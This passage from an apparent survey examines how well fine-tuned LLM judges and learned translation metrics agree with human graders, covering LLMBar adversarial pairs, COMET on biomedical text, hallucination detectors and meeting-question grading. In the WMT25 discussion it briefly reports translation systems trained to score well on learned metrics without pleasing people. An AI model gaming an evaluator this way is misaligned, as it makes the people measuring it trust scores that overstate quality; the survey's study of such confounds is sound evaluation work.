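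A natural set of 100 pairs comes from existing preference data, cleaned by hand. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse response tends to look better. For most of these, the team paired a weak model's answer to the real instruction with a stronger source's answer to a similar but different one. The second answer is typically more polished but doesn't follow the real instruction. For the rest, the team asked GPT-4 for impressive but unhelpful responses or wrote the pairs themselves.

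Huang and colleagues ran the released judges on LLMBar. The adversarial column averages their results over the benchmark's four adversarial sets, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Range over the four adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 31.1% | 23–47% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 26.7% | 17–43% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 28.3% | 21–47% |
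| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 25.0% | 17–33% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 73.1% | 64–77% |

A judge that could not tell the responses apart would score about 50%. These judges scored well below that, so something about the worse responses attracted them. (Prometheus was also at a disadvantage because the test used a pairwise prompt, and it had trained only on single responses.)

The low scores are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs to be misleading. They showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based evaluators, in both orders, and dropped it if most of the eight verdicts were right. A model with weaknesses similar to ChatGPT's would do badly on the remaining pairs, with or without judge training. Zeng and colleagues did not filter the natural pairs this way, so the gap on those pairs, where the judges scored 53–70% and GPT-4 scored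 93.5%, is better evidence.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the bias either. Zeng and colleagues found that prompted ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B-Chat also scored below chance on the adversarial pairs. Auto-J and Prometheus were both fine-tuned from smaller versions of LLaMA-2-Chat. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also reports that prompted judges often rely on superficial cues.

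An earlier version of the study by Huang and colleagues suggested another source, namely that training models to write fluent text leads them to prefer it. The evidence was that a DeBERTa judge, which cannot write text, averaged 40% on the adversarial sets, better than the four larger judges. But DeBERTa was still below chance on three of the four sets, so it shows much the same preference. The published version leaves DeBERTa out of this comparison.

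All four released judges were built on models from 2023, and a newer base model helps a good deal. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on JudgeLM's training data. The two judges averaged 56.1% and 55.0% on the adversarial sets, against 31.1% for the original JudgeLM-7B. This gain came from much the same grades, but it left both judges only a little above chance, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one. After further training on Chatbot Arena votes with the paper's own method, the two judges reached 65.0% and 70.2%.

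Some small models now judge well on other material without being trained as judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 matched the verdicts the study treated as correct nearly 90% of the time across eight benchmarks.

### What happens when the prompt changes

If a judge has become a classifier for one template, new instructions in the prompt should have little effect. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking judges to assess a single aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and comparing the results with those from their ordinary prompts. Auto-J spotted made-up facts in answers to questions with 58.3% accuracy when the prompt asked about factuality and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9%. Results on summaries, dialogues and toxic messages were similar, with the single-aspect prompt slightly worse each time.

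Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions, but one of their results suggests otherwise. On SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. This prompt may have worked better than the factuality prompt because of its wording. The factuality prompt only added a few words asking for a grade on factuality, while the safety prompt spelled out what counts as unsafe, including profanity, insults and threats. Auto-J may therefore respond only to a detailed definition. The study gives no results for GPT-4 with the general prompt, so it is unclear how much a strong model would have gained from the few words about factuality.

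Adding two to four graded examples to the prompt did not help the fine-tuned judges. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test set and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's, while PandaLM's accuracy barely changed. This is poor evidence for the classifier claim because GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9% on PandaLM's test set. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on one test set and fell on the other.

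The two kinds of judge differed more clearly when asked for reasons before the verdict. GPT-3.5 gained 2.7 and 5.6 points on the two tests, and GPT-4 gained 1.3 on the one test where the researchers tried it. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format. Huang and colleagues also trained a new JudgeLM to write its explanation first, but its accuracy on PandaLM's test set was 70.8%, compared with 72.7% for a version trained without explanations. With explanations written by OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model, accuracy was only 66.5%.

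Zeng and colleagues added a short list of rules to the prompt of GPT-4, a general-purpose model, such as checking first whether a response carries out the instruction. This raised its average on LLMBar's adversarial sets from 73.1% to 80.8%. Users of JudgeLM or PandaLM probably can't count on such a gain from a better prompt.

### The same model with and without judge training

Comparing a base model before and after judge training removes the difference in ability between a small judge and GPT-4, and fine-tuning looks better in this comparison. Training mostly helps when the base model is weak or the test resembles the training data, and it can make a good base model slightly worse. Prometheus, for example, had a weak base model and agreed with people on FLASK better than that model did.

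In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 at three sizes to judge text in many languages. They compared each judge with its base model on RewardBench, a general English test of choosing the better response, and on LitEval, which uses Kendall's τ to measure agreement with human rankings of literary translations.

| Size | RewardBench, base | RewardBench, trained | LitEval, base | LitEval, trained |
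|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 69.4% | 70.3% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 7 billion | 78.2% | 76.8% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 82.4% | 79.7% | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The gains on literary translation are large, but the training data included 80,000 graded translations, so the models had been trained on the task, even if not on these books. Accuracy also rose at every model size on MM-Eval, a multilingual test, by 9 points for the largest model. On general English responses, training slightly raised the smallest model's accuracy but lowered the largest model's by 2.7 points.

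*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus on less familiar material: 700 conversations from a commercial chat service, which experts had scored from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. The paper measured agreement mainly with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and penalises large misses more than small ones. Qwen2.5-14B, which had not been trained as a judge, scored the same conversations in three output formats.

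| Judge | Output | Krippendorff's alpha | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-14B | Reasons, then score | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasons, then score | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Score, then reasons | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Score only | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Training doubled alpha in the format that M-Prometheus learned. But when the untrained model gave its score first, it did better than M-Prometheus. The advantage is modest, since the gap of about 0.07 is only slightly larger than the variation in M-Prometheus's result between subsets of the data. Sun and colleagues consider the trained judge tied to its format, so a user could not easily get the same improvement from it.

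In the reasons-first format, training doubled alpha but raised Pearson correlation only from 0.48 to 0.53. Alpha, unlike Pearson, falls when a judge's scores are too high, too low or too bunched together. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using the scale better, with only a small improvement in telling satisfying conversations from unsatisfying ones.

Training also tends to make judges more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six fine-tuned judges with their base models on pairs of similar responses. They measured how often a judge failed to reverse its verdict when the two responses swapped places. Training lowered this rate for five of the six judges, for example from 77% to 59% for the smaller Prometheus 2 and from 57% to 44% for Skywork-Critic-8B. The rate rose from 69% to 76% for JudgeLRM-3B,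 an increase that Feng and colleagues attribute to biases in the training data.

These results provide little evidence about shortcuts, because a judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues did find that less consistent models made more errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. But they measured this on 13 prompted models, and a fine-tuned judge could become more consistent by relying more on a shortcut.

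## Unfamiliar subject matter: evidence from translation and fact-checking

The most controlled evidence on unfamiliar subject matter comes from machine translation, where researchers were training small language models to grade translations before LLM judges existed. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested these models on biomedical text, where the models lost on average about two-thirds of their advantage over simple word matching.

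### How a learned translation metric works

The older automatic metrics have no weights to train and compare a translation with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU counts shared word sequences, chrF counts shared character sequences, and TER counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

COMET, one of the most common learned metrics, starts from XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual language model. The model turns the source sentence s, the translation t and the reference r into vectors, and a small network on top turns these into a score. Training brings that score close to the human score y by reducing the average squared error:

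L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [f_θ(sᵢ, tᵢ, rᵢ) − yᵢ]²

COMET learns from people's grades, whereas Prometheus learned from GPT-4's, so a teacher model's mistakes cannot explain any loss of agreement.

Most of these grades come from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs contests for translation systems and for metrics. The contests often use the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. After the 2022 contest, its organisers described fine-tuned metrics as robust to different domains. Zouhar and colleagues wondered whether the metrics looked strong partly because their training and test texts were similar.

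Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, argues that models that grade translations without a reference translation are more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation systems are. A translation system can often generalise if it has enough text in both languages, but a grader needs human annotations, which are scarce and expensive to collect.

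### The biomedical data

Zouhar and colleagues used abstracts of biomedical papers that 21 systems had translated, in 11 language directions, for a 2021 WMT contest. They commissioned new reference translations because non-native speakers or even translation software might have produced the existing ones. Linguists with biomedical experience then marked each error in the systems' translations and rated its severity using MQM, an annotation scheme that is also standard at WMT. MQM gives a translation a lower score for more numerous or more serious errors. One linguist graded all the translations of a given document. This produced about 25,000 graded segments, most of them single sentences.

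To see how unfamiliar the text was, the team compared the English vocabulary A of one domain with the vocabulary B of another:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Biomedical text has the most distinctive vocabulary, but not by a wide margin. Its overlap with the four WMT domains averaged 0.436, while the overlap of those domains with one another averaged from 0.486 for news to 0.582 for conversation. News overlaps slightly less with e-commerce, another WMT domain (0.349), than with biomedical text (0.359).

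The errors differed more clearly.

| | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with no errors | 45% | 72% |
| Errors rated major or critical | 26% | 52% |
| Errors of fluency | 47% | 66% |
| Errors of accuracy | 44% | 18% |
| Average score of a segment with errors | −4.1 | −7.6 |

The biomedical translations contained errors less often, but those errors were more serious. Some of the difference may come from the annotators, since a linguist who works on medical texts may be stricter about a slip in wording than one who works on news. The study therefore probably includes some concept shift as well as covariate shift.

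### Measuring the loss

Kendall's τ between human scores and a 2021 version of COMET was 0.309 on WMT text and 0.284 on biomedical text. It would be a mistake to treat the difference of 0.025 as the effect of the domain, because a correlation also depends on which translations are in the test. Suppose that the true quality of translations has a standard deviation of σ and that a metric adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of ε. Its Pearson correlation with true quality is then

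r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

With a metric error of ε = 1, the correlation is 0.89 if the spread in quality is σ = 2 but 0.45 if σ = 0.5, although the metric is equally precise in both cases. A set in which 72% of segments have no errors has fewer differences for a metric to detect. Agreement between human annotators also varies substantially by domain, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

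Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how much better each metric did than word matching on the same text:

gain = τ(metric) − [τ(BLEU) + τ(chrF) + τ(TER)] / 3

If biomedical translations are harder for every metric to rank, the difficulty should lower both terms and largely cancel out. The published correlations, averaged by metric type, are as follows.

| Type of metric | τ, WMT | τ, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
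|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model without training on grades (BERTScore, Prism) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned on human grades (COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Prompted model (GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

The calculation assumes that word matching works equally well in both domains and that a given difference in τ, such as 0.05, means the same thing whether τ is high or low. Zouhar and colleagues state both assumptions.

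The first assumption is doubtful. From WMT to biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The average gain of the fine-tuned metrics would have dropped by 0.15 with BLEU as the only baseline, but by 0.03 with only TER. Their gain therefore shrank against either baseline, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The raw correlations support the same conclusion without a baseline. They fell for all seven fine-tuned metrics and rose for all three metrics that used a language model without training it on grades. One of those three, BERTScore, uses the same base model as COMET and compares the model's internal vectors for the words in the translation and the reference. Its correlation rose from 0.216 to 0.227.

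GEMBA fits this explanation less well. It asks a large commercial model for a score, with no fine-tuning on grades, yet its agreement with human graders fell even more than that of the fine-tuned metrics. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain the drop because the model's training data were secret. The model may have seen WMT material in training, or the biomedical set may be hard for language models to grade for some other reason.

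### Tests of the cause

Zouhar and colleagues next retrained COMET on three language directions to find out where the weakness came from.

COMET's results do not fit one possible explanation, forgetting, in which the model starts with a general ability to judge translations and loses it as it specialises in WMT text. COMET first trains on overall quality scores and then on MQM scores. After one pass through the overall scores, its τ was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. After eight further passes through the MQM scores, the figures were 0.323 and 0.270. Forgetting would have made the biomedical figure start high and fall sharply, but it was already lower than the WMT figure after the first pass and fell only slightly afterwards.

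The base model might also have known too little about medicine, so the team trained XLM-RoBERTa further on biomedical text before building the metrics on it. BERTScore improved, but COMET did not. The extra training apparently didn't help COMET while the human grades it learned from still came only from WMT.

Training COMET on biomedical judgments raised its τ on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments, and to 0.328 with 6,000. The first thousand gave more than half of the improvement. So COMET's design can handle biomedical text. However, the training judgments came from the same translation systems and the same group of annotators as the test set, though on different documents. COMET could therefore have learned the systems' typical errors or the annotators' habits as well as the subject matter. A test set with new systems and annotators would help separate these effects.

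In a follow-up, *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their own version of COMET on about 10,000 biomedical segments. Its τ_b on biomedical text rose from 0.117 to 0.169, while its average error fell from 35.7 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the fall in error must come from learning the grading scale. When the team converted MQM annotations into scores, they subtracted only 5 points for a major error, so nearly all the biomedical segments scored close to 100. A model trained mainly on overall quality scores would predict much lower numbers.

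On ordinary WMT text, fine-tuning lowered Pearson correlation from 0.105 to 0.060 but raised τ_b from 0.079 to 0.132. Züfle and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as poor on standard text, which is true only of Pearson correlation. Training on both biomedical and WMT data from the start gave a τ_b of 0.141 on biomedical text and 0.187 on WMT text, so a model could learn one domain without getting worse on the other.

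Despite its losses, COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in the original study. Its strongest version had a τ of 0.284, compared with 0.267 for the best version of Prism and 0.213 for BLEU. But COMET's lead over BLEU was only 0.071, down from 0.175 on WMT text, and BLEURT, another fine-tuned metric, fell to 0.100, well below BLEU. Good results on news are not enough to predict whether a fine-tuned metric will still beat BLEU on unfamiliar material.

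### Translation metrics since 2024

The biomedical study covers one unfamiliar domain and grades sentences without their context. It did not test whether the metrics still rank whole translation systems correctly, because too few systems had entered the contest. Comparable data from other fields are rare. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) describes human-graded sets for Chinese poetry and web novels, each with fewer than 1,000 scores.

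Learned metrics did badly at the 2025 WMT contest, but subject matter was only one of many changes. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how often metrics ranked two translations of the same text the same way people did. chrF, which is not a learned metric, scored 0.554, COMET's 2022 version 0.539, and MetricX-25, a much larger fine-tuned model, 0.530. The organisers had chosen texts for their difficulty, used longer passages and added languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai.

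Some of the translation systems had also been trained to score well on learned metrics, so their translations could earn high scores without pleasing people. When Lavie and colleagues removed systems that might have been trained this way, COMET's agreement with the human ranking of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. Most of COMET's disadvantage in ranking systems therefore came from including those systems and had little to do with the subjects of the translations.

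*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints results from the 2026 contest, where COMET and chrF again scored close together. On an average of system-level and segment-level agreement, chrF scored 0.746 and COMET 0.736. Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted without a reference translation, scored 0.830. These averages combine several kinds of text, so they cannot show which metrics work best on an unfamiliar subject. But they suggest that GEMBA's poor biomedical result may no longer be typical of prompted models.

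Style may matter as much as topic. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, disagreed with a prompted judge on 21–50% of conversations and social media posts, but on only about 10% of more formal texts such as how-to guides. People did not settle the disagreements, so the prompted judge may have been wrong rather than xCOMET. The reference translations were also rather formal, which would lower xCOMET's scores for suitably casual translations. Biomedical abstracts differ from WMT text in style as well as subject, so the loss in the biomedical study is not necessarily due to medical terms.

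### A fact-checking model on biomedical claims

A hallucination detector is a narrower kind of judge that decides whether a source text supports the claims in a response. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned the small model DeBERTa-v3 on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a general dataset of answers, dialogues and summaries. Half of the responses are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half to contain errors.

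The detector had an F1 score of 0.915 on held-out HaluEval examples. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong responses that the detector flags. F1 fell to 0.517 when Chundru and Biswas tested the detector on 106 pairs from SciFact, each made up of a biomedical claim and evidence from a research abstract that supports or contradicts it.

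An F1 of 0.517 sounds like half-decent performance, but it isn't. The detector called nearly every claim a hallucination. If a share p of the claims are false, a detector that flags all of them has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every claim in SciFact as false, when 37 of the 106 are false, would give an F1 of 0.517 and an accuracy of 0.349, exactly the published figures. On HaluEval, where half the responses are false, the same approach would give an F1 of 0.667. Part of the fall in F1 from 0.915 on HaluEval to 0.517 on SciFact therefore comes from SciFact's lower share of false items.

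AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on that share. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.977 on HaluEval to 0.515. The second figure is uncertain because there were so few test items, but even the top of its 95% interval, roughly 0.40 to 0.63, is far below 0.977. A stricter threshold for flagging claims would not have helped, because the detector's scores hardly separated true claims from false ones.

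Chundru and Biswas attribute the failure to technical vocabulary, cautious scientific phrasing and reasoning from citations. The detector may also have relied on shortcuts in the way ChatGPT writes false answers. When they removed the source texts from HaluEval, overall F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, a drop they take as proof that the detector checks responses against the source. This is reasonable for summaries, where F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. But on question answering it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector could spot nearly all the false answers without the source and had little need to learn to check them against it. Judging answers without the source would not work on SciFact if false claims there read just like true ones.

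They next trained three detectors on 484 SciFact examples.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact only | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical research text, was clearly the best. The differences in AUROC among the other three are too small to mean much with 106 items.

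This result may differ from the COMET experiment, in which biomedical text gave no benefit, because PubMedBERT also trained on labelled biomedical claims, while COMET's grades still came from WMT. A base model pretrained on text from the field may help only when the judge also trains on graded examples from that field. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. Chundru and Biswas also did not measure how a DeBERTa trained on neither dataset performs on SciFact, so it is unclear whether HaluEval training made the first detector worse at biomedical claims or simply failed to help.

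### Prometheus 2 across subject areas

For Prometheus 2, by contrast, the kind of reasoning matters more than the subject. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, compared the larger Prometheus 2 model with other detectors on six sets of answers from retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using documents found by a search. The detectors had to score incorrect answers lower than correct ones without seeing a reference answer. They included a prompted judge based on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and Cleanlab's TLM, which also used GPT-4o-mini but combined several checks on each answer.

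| Dataset | Material | Most accurate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus 2 and TLM |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus 2 and the prompted judge |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complex ideas | Prometheus 2 and TLM, though neither did very well |
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with arithmetic | TLM and the prompted judge |
| FinanceBench | Company filings | TLM and the prompted judge |
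| DROP | Wikipedia passages, with counting and sorting | TLM, then the prompted judge |

Sardana published the code in the repository of Cleanlab, the company that makes TLM, so TLM's success should be viewed with some caution. This possible conflict of interest is less of a concern for the comparison between Prometheus 2 and the prompted judge.

Prometheus 2 was among the best detectors on PubmedQA, which uses medical abstracts, but was of little use on DROP, where a typical question asks which American football team scored fewer points in the first half. This suggests that specialist vocabulary was not the main obstacle. Financial questions are also specialist, but many of them require arithmetic too. Even FinanceBench, which Sardana describes as straightforward, includes a question that requires dividing a company's cash flow by its liabilities.

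Prometheus 2 had some help with the medical questions from its rubric, which Sardana adjusted for each dataset. The PubmedQA version describes in detail how an answer can misuse terminology or go beyond the evidence. The same rubric format could not make up for the model's inability to calculate. That inability may have come from the base model, Mixtral, rather than from judge training, but Sardana did not test Mixtral on its own. A company that wants Prometheus 2 to check answers about its accounts should test it separately on questions that need calculation, because good results on questions about the company's written policies could hide the problem.

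## Masked names and transcribed speech

The meeting answers that Prometheus graded poorly came from recorded speech and used tags such as [PERSON3] in place of names. Both features were probably rare in its training data. Tags could well confuse a weak judge, but there is little direct evidence that they do, and one of Prometheus's worst published mistakes on meeting questions involves no tag.

*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tags were added to the ELITR Minuting Corpus to comply with European data-protection law. Square brackets mark a person who is mentioned, and round brackets mark the speaker.

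### How a placeholder could mislead a judge

Suppose a question asks who will book a room, and the whole reference answer is [PERSON1]. One assistant answers [PERSON11], which is wrong. Another gives the right person in a full sentence. A crude way to measure how alike two texts look is to count the pairs of neighbouring characters they share:

overlap = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the reference + pairs in the response)

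The table compares the tags with invented names, where Petra is the right answer and Tomas the wrong one.

| Response | With tags | Overlap | With names | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | [PERSON11] | 0.94 | Tomas | 0 |
| Right person, full sentence | [PERSON1] will book it. | 0.53 | Petra will book it. | 0.36 |

The wrong answer looks more like the reference than the right answer does when the text uses tags, but less like it when the text uses names. The tokens a language model reads overlap in a similar way, though the model doesn't count character pairs. Llama-2, the base model of Prometheus, splits numbers into single digits, so the two tags differ only by an extra 1. Training probably did little to teach Prometheus that one digit can decide a grade, because the training references were mostly long replies in which a changed digit would seldom matter much.

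A judge might also mistake a correct answer containing tags for an unfinished template, because words in square brackets often mark blanks to fill in in ordinary writing, as in "Dear [Name]". Tags also remove clues that names provide. "She" more likely refers to Petra than to Tomas, and Tom is probably short for Tomas, but the tags for two people differ only by a number.

The tags are still readable, since GPT-4 graded the same meeting answers and agreed closely with people. A judge that confuses similar tags should also score too generously, because it would miss wrong names, but Prometheus scored the best assistant's answers far too low. Mixing up people may have added errors, but it can't explain those low scores.

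### Prometheus and the AutoMin 2025 questions

The AutoMin 2025 contest, which covered writing minutes and answering questions about meetings, reused the 130 test questions from ELITR-Bench. The organisers collected no new human grades. They scored the answers with GPT-4o alone because GPT-4 had agreed well with people in the original study.

One team, Kang, Vartampetian and colleagues (2025), had both people and Prometheus-13B grade the English answers of their three systems in *GETALP@AutoMin 2025*. One system worked from retrieved passages, one from descriptions of the passages' meaning, and one from both. The table also includes the organisers' GPT-4o scores.

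| Grader | Passages | Passages and descriptions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.65 | 5.55 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 4.34 | 2.73 |
| Prometheus | 4.09 | 3.35 | 2.46 |

GPT-4o scored every system 1.1 to 1.2 points lower than people did, so it kept the differences between systems almost intact. Its scale started at 1 and the other two started at 2, which may explain part of the gap. Prometheus scored the systems 1.5 to 2.2 points lower than people did, and it put the first two 0.74 points apart, while people put them 0.10 apart. These are only averages, and each person graded a different part of the data, so we cannot tell from the study how well the people agreed with one another.

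Kang and colleagues list three answers that people scored 8 or 10 but Prometheus scored 2, its lowest score for an answer in the right language. In one case, the question was who is leaving the project, the reference was "[PERSON10]", and the answer was "[PERSON10] will be leaving." The tags match exactly, so confusion between two people cannot be the reason for the low score. Another case, which had no tag, was a question about the deadline for a PhD programme. The reference was "End of the year", and the answer gave the same deadline in a full sentence. In both cases the reference was only a fragment, which may have caused the low scores. Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is.

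Masking tags disrupted grading in the Czech version of the task. Answers in the wrong language were supposed to get a 0, but zeros also appeared when the reference was just a tag such as [ORGANIZATION1], which counts as English. Kang and colleagues excluded all zeros from their analysis.

### Names in other judging tasks

The most direct test of hiding names used prompted judges on a different task. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) showed GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 pairs of database records, 500 from each of three datasets, all of them true matches. They asked for a score from 0 to 10. Depending on the prompt, the score rated either a system's decision about whether the two records describe the same thing or the judge's own confidence that they do. The researchers then anonymized the names and asked again.

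On biomedical records, hiding the names lowered the score by more than 2 points in 18% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. On the two general datasets, which cover topics such as films, it did so in at most 16%. Other changes to the biomedical records, such as removing half of the evidence, did so in at most 7%. One long prompt told judges to ignore anything they remembered about the records. Compared with a minimal prompt, it cut the share of pairs with large drops from hiding names from 66% to 18% for GPT-4o-mini but raised it from 48% to 69% for Claude.

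Ravideshik and Kejriwal suggest that these medical entries were rare in the judges' training data, so the judges relied on the entries' names. But a medical term is also good evidence of what a record describes, so lower confidence without it may be justified. The tags in ELITR-Bench remove less information, because each person keeps the same tag throughout a meeting and the correct grade does not change. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's study is therefore weak evidence about grading meeting answers, and it did not test any fine-tuned judge.

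Learned translation metrics are closer to fine-tuned judges, and they handle even ordinary names poorly. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) showed this for COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had a translation system produce 100 versions of each sentence, then used a metric to pick the version most similar, on average, to the rest. If the metric isn't sensitive enough to names and numbers, some of the chosen versions will contain wrong ones.

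When translations were chosen with the character-matching metric chrF++, 4.6% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET. One sentence chosen with COMET said a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970, a one-digit error much like writing [PERSON1] for [PERSON11]. For people's names in English-to-German translation, the F1 score for matching the reference was 62% with chrF++ and 53–54% with COMET, compared with 78% for a second human translation.

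COMET can detect such errors. In an earlier test, it usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But it seems to give a wrong name or number too little weight when candidates have several kinds of flaw. Retraining the 2020 version on artificial examples raised its F1 for names from 54% to 60%, still below chrF++. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) describe the same weakness and reduce it by giving the metric extra information about sentences and words during training. Replacing tags with ordinary names might therefore leave a judge with much the same problem.

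### What transcribed speech adds

An average transcript in the ELITR corpus has about 7,000 words, six speakers and 727 turns. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) reviewed the difficulties of such transcripts in *What's under the hood*. Speakers interrupt and repeat themselves, refer back to earlier turns, and leave out what everyone in the room already knows. A decision might consist of a suggestion, an objection twenty turns later and a final "okay, let's do that". Speech-recognition errors can make the transcript even harder to follow.

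Prometheus graded the meeting answers without the transcripts, so these difficulties matter less for those answers than for summaries, which a judge often has to check against the transcript.

Simple metrics do badly on meeting summaries. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues had four graduate students mark eight kinds of error in summaries of 35 meetings, then compared the marks with automatic scores for one model's summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, fell when information was missing (a correlation of −0.40) but hardly changed when the summary contained made-up content (0.05). In about a third of the combinations of metric and error, the score stayed about the same or even rose when the error was present. But with only 35 summaries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 in size to be distinguishable from zero, and most did not.

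Prompted judges do better, but not on every kind of error. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) tested their judge MESA on 170 meeting summaries. MESA has several copies of GPT-4o look for one kind of error at a time and challenge each other's findings. A second version also received feedback based on human annotations. G-Eval, an existing method, asks a model for scores in a single step. A good judge gives a lower score when an error is present, so more strongly negative correlations are better.

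| Error | ROUGE-1 | G-Eval | MESA | MESA with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.13 | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.69 |
| Unclear or wrong references | 0.06 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Missing information | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Made-up content | 0.13 | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.33 |

A judge can spot repetition by reading only the summary. To find missing or made-up content, it has to search the meeting transcript, and on these errors even the more elaborate method agrees only weakly with human graders.

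Gong, Ai and colleagues (2025) report a large drop from news to meetings in *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*. GPT-4o's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.95 with human scores on short news summaries, but prompted GPT judges reached only 0.5 on meetings. The 0.5 is unreliable because it appears to come from ranking just three summarising models, where swapping two neighbours lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. The meeting judges were also compared with GPT-4o's checks of each summary against key facts from a human-written one, not with human grades. The paper's own method, CREAM, ranked the same three models perfectly, but a ranking of three models is weak evidence.

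The clearer problem in these results is inflated scores. Working from the transcripts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rated every model's summaries at least 98.9% complete, while the reference scores ranged from 55% to 78%. For factual accuracy, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.38 on a public benchmark and 0.11 on 139 examples from a company's Zoom meetings. Factual errors were rare in the Zoom data, which by itself would lower the correlation.

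Shinde and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for meeting minutes with human judgements from the 2023 AutoMin contest. The correlations were 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance, lower than ROUGE-1's 0.3. On questions about meetings from the same corpus, with the same kind of tags, GPT-4 had correlated with the expert at 0.82. The versions of GPT-4 and the human graders also differed, but the difference in task probably matters more. For the questions, GPT-4 had a short reference answer, while for the minutes it had to check a long text against a whole transcript. It could still spot gross failures. When a mix-up attached 45 sets of minutes to the wrong meetings, GPT-4 scored them clearly lower on everything except grammar.

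In *MeetBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for meeting assistants, the prompted judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores before any adjustment to match them. So a judge can agree well with people on meeting material, at least if it is a capable model.

### Fine-tuned fact-checkers on interviews and meetings

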